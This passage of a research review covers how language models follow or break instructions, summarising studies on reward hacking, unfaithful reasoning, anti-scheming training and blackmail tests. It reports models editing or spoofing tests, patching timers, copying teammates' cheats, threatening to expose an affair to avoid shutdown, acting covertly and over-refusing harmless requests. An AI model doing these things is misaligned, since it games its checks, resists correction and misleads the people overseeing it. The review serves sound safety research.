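*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why language models have common sense and why later systems might lack it. A language model writes what it predicts people would write, so if people usually respond sensibly to a request, the model does too. Byrnes uses invented figures for a hard mathematical proof to illustrate how much learning to predict text contributes. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a network that has learned to predict text with probability 0.1 per cent, and a fully trained model with probability 30 per cent. On these figures, learning to predict text accounts for 47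 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which training raises the probability.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program gives the system a score, called a reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Suppose the refund company wants fewer unresolved complaints. If it writes this in a model's instructions, the model will probably try to resolve them. If it instead trains a model with a program that subtracts a point for every open complaint, closing a complaint unread earns the same score as resolving it. The model doesn't have to misread anything, because the literalness comes from the scoring program, which counts only open complaints.

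Such failures are common in experiments. Byrnes mentions a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, and notes that a system could earn full marks on a coding task by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Some language models exploit a scoring rule even while saying that users would object.

Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to matter far more in future systems, which he thinks will learn in a more brain-like way and won't start by imitating text. They would learn what people want, but that knowledge wouldn't make them want to help. Nobody had built such a system when he wrote. He thinks language models already have a weaker form of this problem, because rewarding them for correct answers favours success by any means. He cites reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones did.

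Developers could replace the simple scoring program with a network trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, as they already do when they train chatbots on human ratings. This is close to Hibbard's proposal, and it leads to a mild form of Yudkowsky's problem. If training pushes hard enough for a high score, the model finds outputs that the scoring network rates highly but no person would, such as the word "bean" over and over. Developers prevent this by penalising the model for moving too far from the original model. Byrnes imagines a critic pointing out that a chatbot that prints "bean" is harmless. He replies that a more powerful form of reinforcement learning would produce a capable agent with strange goals, and that the same penalty wouldn't work because there would be no sensible original model to stay close to.

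He also thinks that a network trained to punish bad behaviour can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". For the systems he expects, he would rather write the reward in readable code, and he guesses that the human genome builds in compassion with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines. His preference is nearly the opposite of Loosemore's advice to spread goals over many constraints. Readable code would let people look for mistakes before training starts, though a system may still learn a goal other than the one the code rewards.

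## Whether models do what they say

Byrnes worries about systems that don't exist yet, but researchers can already test language models. They can give a model an instruction, ask it what the instruction requires, and then watch what it does. Some models follow a rule in every case, while others usually follow it but break it nearly every time after a small change in their input.

### Four links between an instruction and an act

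A system that can repeat the refund rule word for word still needs four more things to follow it:

1. Recall: the rule has to affect the system when the dishwasher email arrives, perhaps long after the system read the rule.
2. Application: the system has to recognise that the email asks for a refund of more than $500.
3. Priority: nothing else, such as an order to clear the inbox by noon, may outweigh the rule.
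4. Execution: once the system has settled on asking a manager, it has to send that message and not the payment.

If a system gets each of the four links right 95 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows the rule about 81 per cent of the time. Most experiments record only the final act, so researchers usually have to infer which link failed.

### Recall

Recall is the hardest link to isolate. The closest evidence comes from *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), which gave 30 models 108 harmful office requests, such as setting a hiring system to show only male candidates. The models could act through 21 ordinary tools, which are programs a model operates by writing commands. In half of the runs, the operator's opening instructions told the model to evaluate requests carefully and refuse unethical ones. The models took the harmful action in 2.76 per cent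 of cases with these instructions and 13.64 per cent without them.

Most of these models would presumably condemn sex discrimination if asked. Yet adding a short passage made them about a fifth as likely to take a harmful action. One explanation is that a professed value often has no effect until the input brings it up. But the passage also contains an instruction to refuse, so it may instead have led the models to give the value higher priority.

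With the ethical instructions in place, Llama-3.1-8B took the harmful action in 1.23 per cent of English cases and 40.22 per cent of Hindi ones. Of the 30 models, 14 did worse in Hindi than in English, 4 did better and 12 did equally well. A language model translated the requests from Portuguese, and nobody systematically checked the translations, so translation errors may explain part of the difference.

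### Application

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to assess 400 descriptions of patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of the patients faced a hazard needing urgent attention. The model flagged 65 of those 144, or 45.1 per cent.

The researchers also trained a probe on the model's internal activity. Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2 per cent of the time. So the model's activity contained most of the information it needed to apply the instruction, but its replies often didn't reflect that information.

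The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the two figures, but they measure different things. A model could rank every case perfectly and still flag few patients if its threshold for warning is high. A high threshold can't fully explain the gap, since the model raised about 40 false alarms while missing 79 hazards.

The choice of cases may also have raised the probe's score. Doctors invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that did nothing but distinguish invented cases from real messages would score about 83 per cent. The researchers also scored the model's replies by searching for keywords, so they counted a warning in unusual words as a miss.

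They then tried to correct the model by changing its activity. The best of their methods recovered 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. Dalton had a similar result with addition. He could read the carries off a network's activity, but switching them rarely changed the answer.

### Priority

Programming tasks make it easy to set up conflicting priorities, because they usually come with both a written description and automatic tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests to contradict the description. In one task, the correct output was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

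GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of realistic software tasks, but only 2.9 per cent of a set of short ones. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the expected result, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

On short tasks with contradictory tests, the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. Under the loosest wordings, GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, each cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. Under the strictest, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent. However, the loosest wording told the models to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model could pass the tests only by disobeying the other part of the instruction. The strictest wording told models to stop and report any flawed test. Any system, however it reasons, might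 behave better when told which demand comes first.

On the realistic tasks, strict wording helped much less, lowering GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting the model stop and ask for a human lowered it further, to 9 per cent, which suggests that GPT-5 cheated largely because it had no other way to finish.

Zhong and colleagues were partly inspired by a 2025 report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It reported that o3 and other leading models cheated on its research tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. One way was to replace the function that tells the time, so that the scoring program measured their speed incorrectly.

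A blog post, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, describes ten more runs of one of these tasks, in which o3 had to speed up a program that trains a model. It cheated in all ten. The blogger suspected that o3 had misunderstood the task, which would be a failure of application, and added a sentence to the prompt saying that o3 had to train its own model and couldn't copy the one supplied. This made no difference. A version of the post published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reports that o3 cheated in only three runs of ten when the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification.

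Attaching a penalty to the rule had a large effect while explaining it had none, so the problem seems to have been the rule's low priority. Ten runs is a small sample, but a drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance. Another small comparison, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, found that o3 cheated far more than four other models, often after being told not to.

Newer models also cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) set 23 computer-hacking tasks under a baseline prompt and two prompts meant to discourage cheating. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model tried to cheat:

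| Model | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2 | not available | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2 | 34.8 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 30.4 | 8.7 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, these percentages mean 7 tasks, then 16, then none. Nobody could have predicted that pattern from what the prompts meant.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Models increasingly work in teams, where each can see what the others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test and was told not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

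Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent cheated. When they could see only honest work, 4 per cent did.

Vaid considers two explanations. The agent may take the accepted cheat as permission and stop treating the rule as binding, which would be a failure of application. Or the cheat may give working code to an agent that had seen no way to pass the test, and the temptation to pass may then outweigh the rule.

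There is evidence that agents cheat both because they think it is permitted and because they have been shown a method. When instructions included one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, although the sentence showed them no method. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which also suggests that permission matters. The evidence for method is that many agents copied cheats marked as rejected in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

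Reminders worked well if they came early enough. One cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. The rule had been in every agent's instructions from the start, so failing to recall it may have been part of the problem. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

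Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so language models don't inevitably copy the cheats they see. The ranking of models may differ in other studies, since Vaid cites one in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Execution

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied execution in a setting simple enough to separate what a model represents from what it does. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal on a small grid. At each step it received the whole grid as text, wrote some reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers used probes of the model's internal activity to estimate where it represented itself on the grid, and inferred from its choices how much it seemed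 to value each position.

The belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by not making the move that these estimates recommend:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Suppose the probes put the model on one square with 90 per cent probability and on another with 10 per cent. Moving up leads to a position worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 1.8. Moving left from either square leads to a position worth 1. The gap is 0.8 if the model moves left and 0 if it moves up.

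Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before reasoning and 0.268 when the model reasoned first. Reasoning seems to bring the model's moves closer to what it represents. But in positions that were new to the probes, the probes found the right square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards, so the smaller gap didn't come from a more accurate representation of the grid.

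These averages are based on rough estimates. The inferred values predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A less precise estimate of position can also shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over many squares makes the four moves look more alike.

The experiments on the reasoning text are more convincing. The researchers interrupted the model at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning (median 0.49). When the model stated a choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before the statement.

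They also gave the model one position on the grid, followed by the beginning of its own reasoning about another position, where it had chosen a different move. The model then assigned 60 to 67 per cent probability to the move that matched this reasoning, and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made from the position it was given. Adding a single sentence saying that its second choice was correct often switched its preference.

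So the written reasoning strongly influences what the model does, even when that reasoning doesn't fit the situation. But a model may have the right information and still not act on it. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model tried to go in a direction blocked by a wall, yet correctly reported the wall when asked.

The gap between what models say and what they do is plainer in office tasks. In the experiment by Bonás and colleagues, models issued a substantive command in 16,822 cases. In 8.57 per cent of these, the model refused or objected in words while taking the harmful action. Qwen3-14B, for example, tried to pay a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. When the researchers replayed such commands in a simulated company, 69 per cent of them changed something in it.

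In another 86.19 per cent of the 16,822 cases, the model did the harmful thing without objecting, so most of the harm came from models whose words matched their conduct. Rates differed greatly between models. Llama-4-Scout included an objection with half of its substantive commands, while GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro issued no substantive commands.

The 8.57 per cent figure is uncertain because a language model judge sorted the cases. On 83 cases that one of the researchers also labelled, only two thirds of the judge's say-do labels were right, and the judge missed some real say-do cases. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimate to 12.89 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 24 per cent.

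### Professed values and advice

A professed value such as kindness is harder to test because it doesn't call for one particular act. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) wrote 4,941 everyday dilemmas and asked models which of ten values, including security, tradition and achievement, their advice should encourage or discourage. In separate runs, the models gave the advice, either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning. A language model then judged which values the advice encouraged.

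The researchers compared four models on 500 of the dilemmas. A score of 1 means that the advice matched the professed values perfectly, and random labels would score about 0.3:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Deliberation lowered the match in three of the four models. The differences are larger than chance would explain, but they are small, and three of the models were old by the time the paper appeared. The judge was also imperfect, with an agreement with human labels of 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

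If a model's stated principle is that advice should encourage security and its advice then doesn't mention security, the scoring counts a mismatch, even if the person's problem was mainly about something else. The low overall scores therefore don't show that the models' advice contradicts their stated principles. Comparing the columns is more informative, because the same scoring applies to both.

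Rakshit and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. They built a system that compares a text with the model's stated values and rewrites it. Rewriting the finished advice raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.577, while rewriting only the reasoning raised it from 0.432 to 0.444. The same kind of judge guided the rewriting and graded the result, which favours the method, but human raters also preferred the rewritten advice about two thirds of the time.

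### Whether written reasoning gives the causes of an answer

If a model's written reasoning gave the real causes of what it was about to do, people could read it and catch a faulty step before the model acted. Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to give those causes than an explanation given afterwards, such as Claude's account of adding by carrying the 1.

A model's written reasoning can still leave out what influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a question. Models usually adopted the hinted answer, often when they would have answered differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to similar problems without planted hints. For example,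 a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model may leave out an influence because it has limited space to write in. Such an omission doesn't necessarily mean the model is misleading people, but readers still can't learn about the influence from the text.

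Whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal activity seems to depend most on the difficulty of the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activity partway through its reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before another model could from reading the text. In effect, the answer was already fixed while the text still treated the question as open. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity moved towards the answer at nearly the same rate, while GPT-OSS-120B's diverged somewhat. Remarks about backtracking or a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so they do seem to reflect changes in the model's internal activity.

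In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put a mistake into one step of a model's reasoning and made it continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, then reached a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time in school arithmetic, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning problems. They conclude that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning in hard tasks but not in easy ones.

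"Decorative" may be too strong, because good reasoners often ignore mistakes. A person who notices a wrong digit in their notes may silently correct it and still depend on the rest of the page. Jia and Mu also argue that a monitor cannot help on hard tasks, because the error spreads before anyone can intervene. That need not be true if the monitor reads the reasoning before the system acts, and the reasoning is most worth reading when it determines the answer.

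*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the task is hard enough that the model needs it. It is hard to tell from appearances whether the model does need it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues looked for concepts that were active inside a model both when it reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. How closely the two sets of concepts matched didn't reliably show whether those concepts drove the answer, so the researchers had to remove the concepts and see whether the answer became less likely.

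*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) takes the most sceptical view, that a chain of thought is only a verbal product of the model's reasoning and never the reasoning itself. The transplant experiments count against this view, as does the sharp fall in accuracy when researchers erase a chain. Still, a chain can help cause an answer without fully describing what caused it. This is a problem for the refund rule, because deciding whether an email asks for a refund is usually easy, and the text reveals least about easy decisions.

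### How far a promise should move a forecast

Suppose the company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a new system will follow the refund rule reliably. When asked, the system answers that it will. How much this should raise the company's confidence depends on how often a system that won't follow the rule would give the same answer.

Say that 95 per cent of systems that comply would promise, and 80 per cent of those that don't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a system which promises will comply is

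(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 0.73

The promise raises the forecast by only three points. If only 20 per cent of non-compliers would promise, the forecast would be 0.665 / 0.725, or about 92 per cent.

The company would learn more if the system declined to promise. With the first set of figures, the system's chance of complying would then be 37 per cent, 33 percentage points below the earlier forecast.

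The first set is probably closer to the truth for current models. Developers train nearly all of them to sound cooperative, regardless of how they later act. If every system promised to cooperate, the promise would carry no information about which ones would. Asking the same system ten times wouldn't help much either, because the same training produces all ten answers.

A test of behaviour can do better. Suppose the company sends the system twenty refund requests in different styles, and 95 per cent of compliant systems but only 20 per cent of non-compliant ones handle them all correctly. Passing would raise the forecast to 92 per cent, but only if the test resembles the conditions in which the system will be used. The agents in Vaid's experiments followed the rule 93 per cent of the time when alone and 6 per cent of the time after seeing a cheat accepted, so a company that tested an agent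 alone and then put it in a team could be badly wrong.

### Intuition or conflicting goals

An ordinary rule-based program has nothing resembling intuition, yet it can also print one policy and follow another, so these gaps don't prove that models act by intuition and only talk in rules. Suppose a programmer gives a program the refund rule and a higher-ranked rule that it must close every request within an hour. If no manager answers a $640 request in time, the program pays it. When asked for its refund policy, it still prints the $500 limit.

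Much of the evidence on cheating fits this explanation of conflicting goals. GPT-5 cheated far less when its instructions specified which demand came first, or when it had an honest way to stop. o3 acted differently when threatened with disqualification, as did Vaid's agents when given a sentence about what the system accepts. A rule-based program might also respond to all of these changes.

Some of the failures of execution could also happen without intuition, since one part of a program can print a refusal while another part carries out the command. Even the transplanted reasoning is ambiguous evidence, because a theorem prover given the wrong premises would also derive the wrong conclusion.

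Other findings are harder to explain by goals alone, because behaviour changed while the rules and incentives stayed much the same. Agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that real agents had written, but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written, although both kinds broke the same rule. The sentence that told gpt-oss-20b to prefer its second choice always worked when the model gave its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, but only 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 95 per cent or more. A program could include a special rule for each effect, but nobody would have a reason to write one. Both effects would be expected if a model retrieves and weighs rules by resemblance, as Smolensky proposed. The difference between English and Hindi is weaker evidence, since a rule-based program might also read one language better than the other.

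The two explanations are compatible, because pattern processing describes how a network settles which of its conflicting goals to act on. They call for different precautions, though. The company can remove a conflict by telling its model that the refund rule comes before speed, but it can find failures of retrieval only by testing.

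## Whether training on written principles changes what models do

If a company's model keeps failing to apply the refund rule, the company can train the model on the rule instead of rewording the prompt. Whether training should work better depends on what produces the model's behaviour. If it comes from learned dispositions, a principle should govern behaviour to the extent that training has built it into them, and a rule that appears only in a prompt should have less influence. If it comes from explicit reasoning, the text of the rule and time to reason should be enough.

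The two predictions overlap, because a model can follow a prompt only if it has learned to follow prompts, just as Smolensky's stored rules depend on fluency in a language. They differ most clearly when a model has the rule in its prompt and room to reason, but its training favours breaking the rule.

Companies now write principles for a model's general conduct as well as for single tasks. Anthropic's document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, is 84 pages long. OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec.

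### Teaching a model to recall its rules

Developers used to apply a written policy only when grading a model's answers. The model in training received the grades but never the policy, so it had to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method, developed by Melody Guan and colleagues, that teaches the model the text itself:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
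2. They give it requests that raise safety questions, each with the relevant part of the policy in the prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and then an answer. A grading model that can see the policy filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining text. The model now has to write the same reasoning without the policy in its input, so it has to learn what the policy contains.
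4. In reinforcement learning, the grading model scores further answers, and the model learns to use its chain of thought more effectively.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to pay for a pornography site without the police tracing the payment. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses.

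OpenAI found that o1 resisted harmful requests much better than GPT-4o while also refusing fewer harmless ones. But o1 writes a long chain of thought and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning the policy from that of thinking for longer. The method also relies on both a learned tendency to recall rules and explicit reasoning about them, so its success fits either prediction.

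One reason to train a policy into a model is to keep prompts short. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that strong reasoning models already give safer answers when the policy is in the prompt, but a full policy makes every prompt long. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used no training. Their models answered with a set of principles in the prompt, evaluated the answer against the principles, criticised it and rewrote it. This made the answers conform significantly better, even to principles far from those emphasised in the models' training.

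This supports the view that text and time to think can be enough, at least when a model can revise its work before acting on it, as when an agent reconsiders a payment before sending it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tries to make such revision a habit. It pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so the model can't succeed by learning one set of principles. Training then builds the skill of applying principles, which Ryle would have called "knowing how", and users supply the principles as text.

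### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used deliberative alignment to change what models do as agents. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short list of principles that forbids covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models in many situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

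The models often remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this awareness makes covert actions less likely, and could not rule out that it explains part of the improvement.

Test recognition would have to be very common to explain the whole drop. Suppose training changed only how often o3 recognises a test, and that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises one but does so 13 per cent of the time otherwise. It would then have to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests to bring the average down to 0.4 per cent. If the original o3 already recognised some of them, the figure would be higher. Test recognition could plausibly explain part of the drop, in which case the rate in real use is higher than 0.4 per cent. The study is still good evidence that training on written principles can change what a model does as well as what it says.

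### Advice, documents and stories

Schoen and colleagues trained models on principles about the same behaviour they tested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked whether more general training would work as well. They studied how the Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. In two other tests, it had a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

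The researchers first generated about 10,000 examples of an AI in similar dilemmas that doesn't misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped only a little. They then generated new examples with an added instruction in the prompt that encouraged the AI to think about honesty, rules and human authority, and removed the instruction before training. The new examples showed the same good conduct but also explained why the AI declined, and training on them worked much better.

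The third set of examples hardly resembled the tests. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much the automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but leaves the exact limit to the people responsible for the grid.

The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests:

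| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining with ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| Declining with ethical reasons, more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last step of preparing the advice, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without that step, giving advice was not enough, and the rate was 19 per cent. The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than whether the examples looked like the tests.

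This is some evidence against a simple version of the disposition view, on which practice at refusing to blackmail should be the best preparation for doing so. It fits a version in which training can build a general tendency to weigh reasons, but it doesn't show that reasoning is enough without training. In one excerpt, a model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and goes ahead because a shutdown would end its mission. After training on advice, a model in the same scenario considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and accepts the shutdown. The reasoning and the conduct changed together, so showing that one caused the other would require an intervention like the transplanted reasoning in the grid experiments.

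Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training directly on dilemmas hadn't reduced misbehaviour in separate audits, and it had made the blackmail test a worse guide to general conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

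The researchers also tried training on text that resembles what a model reads when it first learns language. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, in forms such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Others were stories about AIs that behave well and explain their decisions. Together they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. (These figures come from the blackmail test alone and from differently trained models, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table.)

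Kutasov and colleagues think that a model reverts to what it learned from ordinary text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. They think Claude's expectations of how an AI behaves most likely came from science fiction stories, many of which show AIs behaving less well than Anthropic would like. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character called Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites separate findings that models resist later training and return to tendencies they learned earlier.

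Models that remembered more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, which is evidence against the possibility that models learn to recite it without acting on it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Opus 4.5 still did this.

### How far the effects extend

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects from stories. Midtraining means training a model on documents after it has learned language but before it is trained as an assistant. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that make the right choice, a second on documents about AIs that make the wrong choice, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

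On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. This order disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversation, both of these copies generally behaved as well as the third copy or better. All three had about the same average score when acting as agents, in tests that included some from the covert-action study.

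If the stories worked by giving the model a character to imitate, stories about bad AIs should have made it worse. OpenAI suggests that either kind of story may bring AI misbehaviour to the model's attention, which could later help it learn good behaviour faster. The stories may also make a model better at recognising tests. Either effect could explain part of Anthropic's result.

OpenAI's result doesn't refute Anthropic's, because OpenAI's documents described choices in particular scenarios and did not teach a whole constitution. OpenAI also left out later safety training, which Kutasov and colleagues found worked well with their own documents. Some training does generalize widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests,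 including some on subjects not used in training.

Even so, Anthropic's own researchers still regard the problem as unsolved. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

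This is a judgement about a whole body of work, so no single experiment can settle it. But it is worth taking seriously because Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. The two accounts are compatible, since training on advice and constitution documents can generalise further than training directly on a test and still leave many situations uncovered. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

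### The same principles as prompt, documents and demonstrations

The most direct test of the prediction is to give a model the same principles in different forms. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) did this in *Constitutional adapters*, using Claude's constitution and several small open models, mainly Qwen3.5-4B. In one version they put a summary of the constitution in the prompt. In another they trained the model on about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the constitution, and stored the result in a small set of extra weights called an adapter.

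The prompt worked about as well as the adapter against short, one-message jailbreaks. The researchers then inserted passages from old books between the prompt and the jailbreak. As the passages grew longer, the prompt became less effective, until the model did worse than it did with no prompt. The adapter kept working. It also did much better than the prompt against attackers who built up to a harmful request over several messages. In most tests of misaligned conduct, the adapter had a large effect, while the prompt had no significant effect.

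These results support the prediction that a rule quoted in a prompt is weaker than one trained into the model. They also suggest that this is because the model has to attend to the prompt again each time, while the adapter affects every forward pass. But the summary in the prompt also had far fewer examples and explanations than the 45 million tokens of advice and stories used to train the adapter, and a small model may be unusually bad at reasoning from a summary. Part of the adapter's protection may also come from general caution, since the strongest version, from which the researchers had subtracted the effects of similar training without ethical content, refused between 10 and 18 percentage points more harmless requests.

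Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, compared training on documents with training on demonstrations. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage. The researchers trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of rules for choosing ships, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which the ship the charter required was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

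The researchers repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the sample decisions, or 2 per cent, with ones that put profit above the charter. The model's decisions then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, its answers still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before. The researchers created this gap between the model's answers and its decisions on purpose, and interviewing the model about the charter would not have revealed it.

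The size of the drop is understandable. The other 98 per cent of the decisions fitted both motives, but only choosing the most profitable ship fitted all 8,192, so a careful statistician might also have concluded that profit was the goal. The documents acted like an initial expectation, which determined the motive when the demonstrations fitted both but was overridden when they favoured one. This is still a practical problem, because a developer can hardly guarantee that a large set of training examples contains no mistakes that all favour the same wrong motive.

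Demonstrations were also more reliable for teaching particular rules. In another experiment, the sample decisions demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised its compliance from 19 to 53 per cent. The gain was smaller when the researchers removed examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

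The gap remained even when a model could reason before choosing. The researchers trained a different model on the charter documents and then used reinforcement learning on the ambiguous decisions. In its chain of thought, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word to narrow down the ships, then chose the most profitable one anyway.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its constitution

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, created the case in which the two predictions differ most clearly. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They used documents, examples and rewards, so the model had learned the rules in every form discussed above. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

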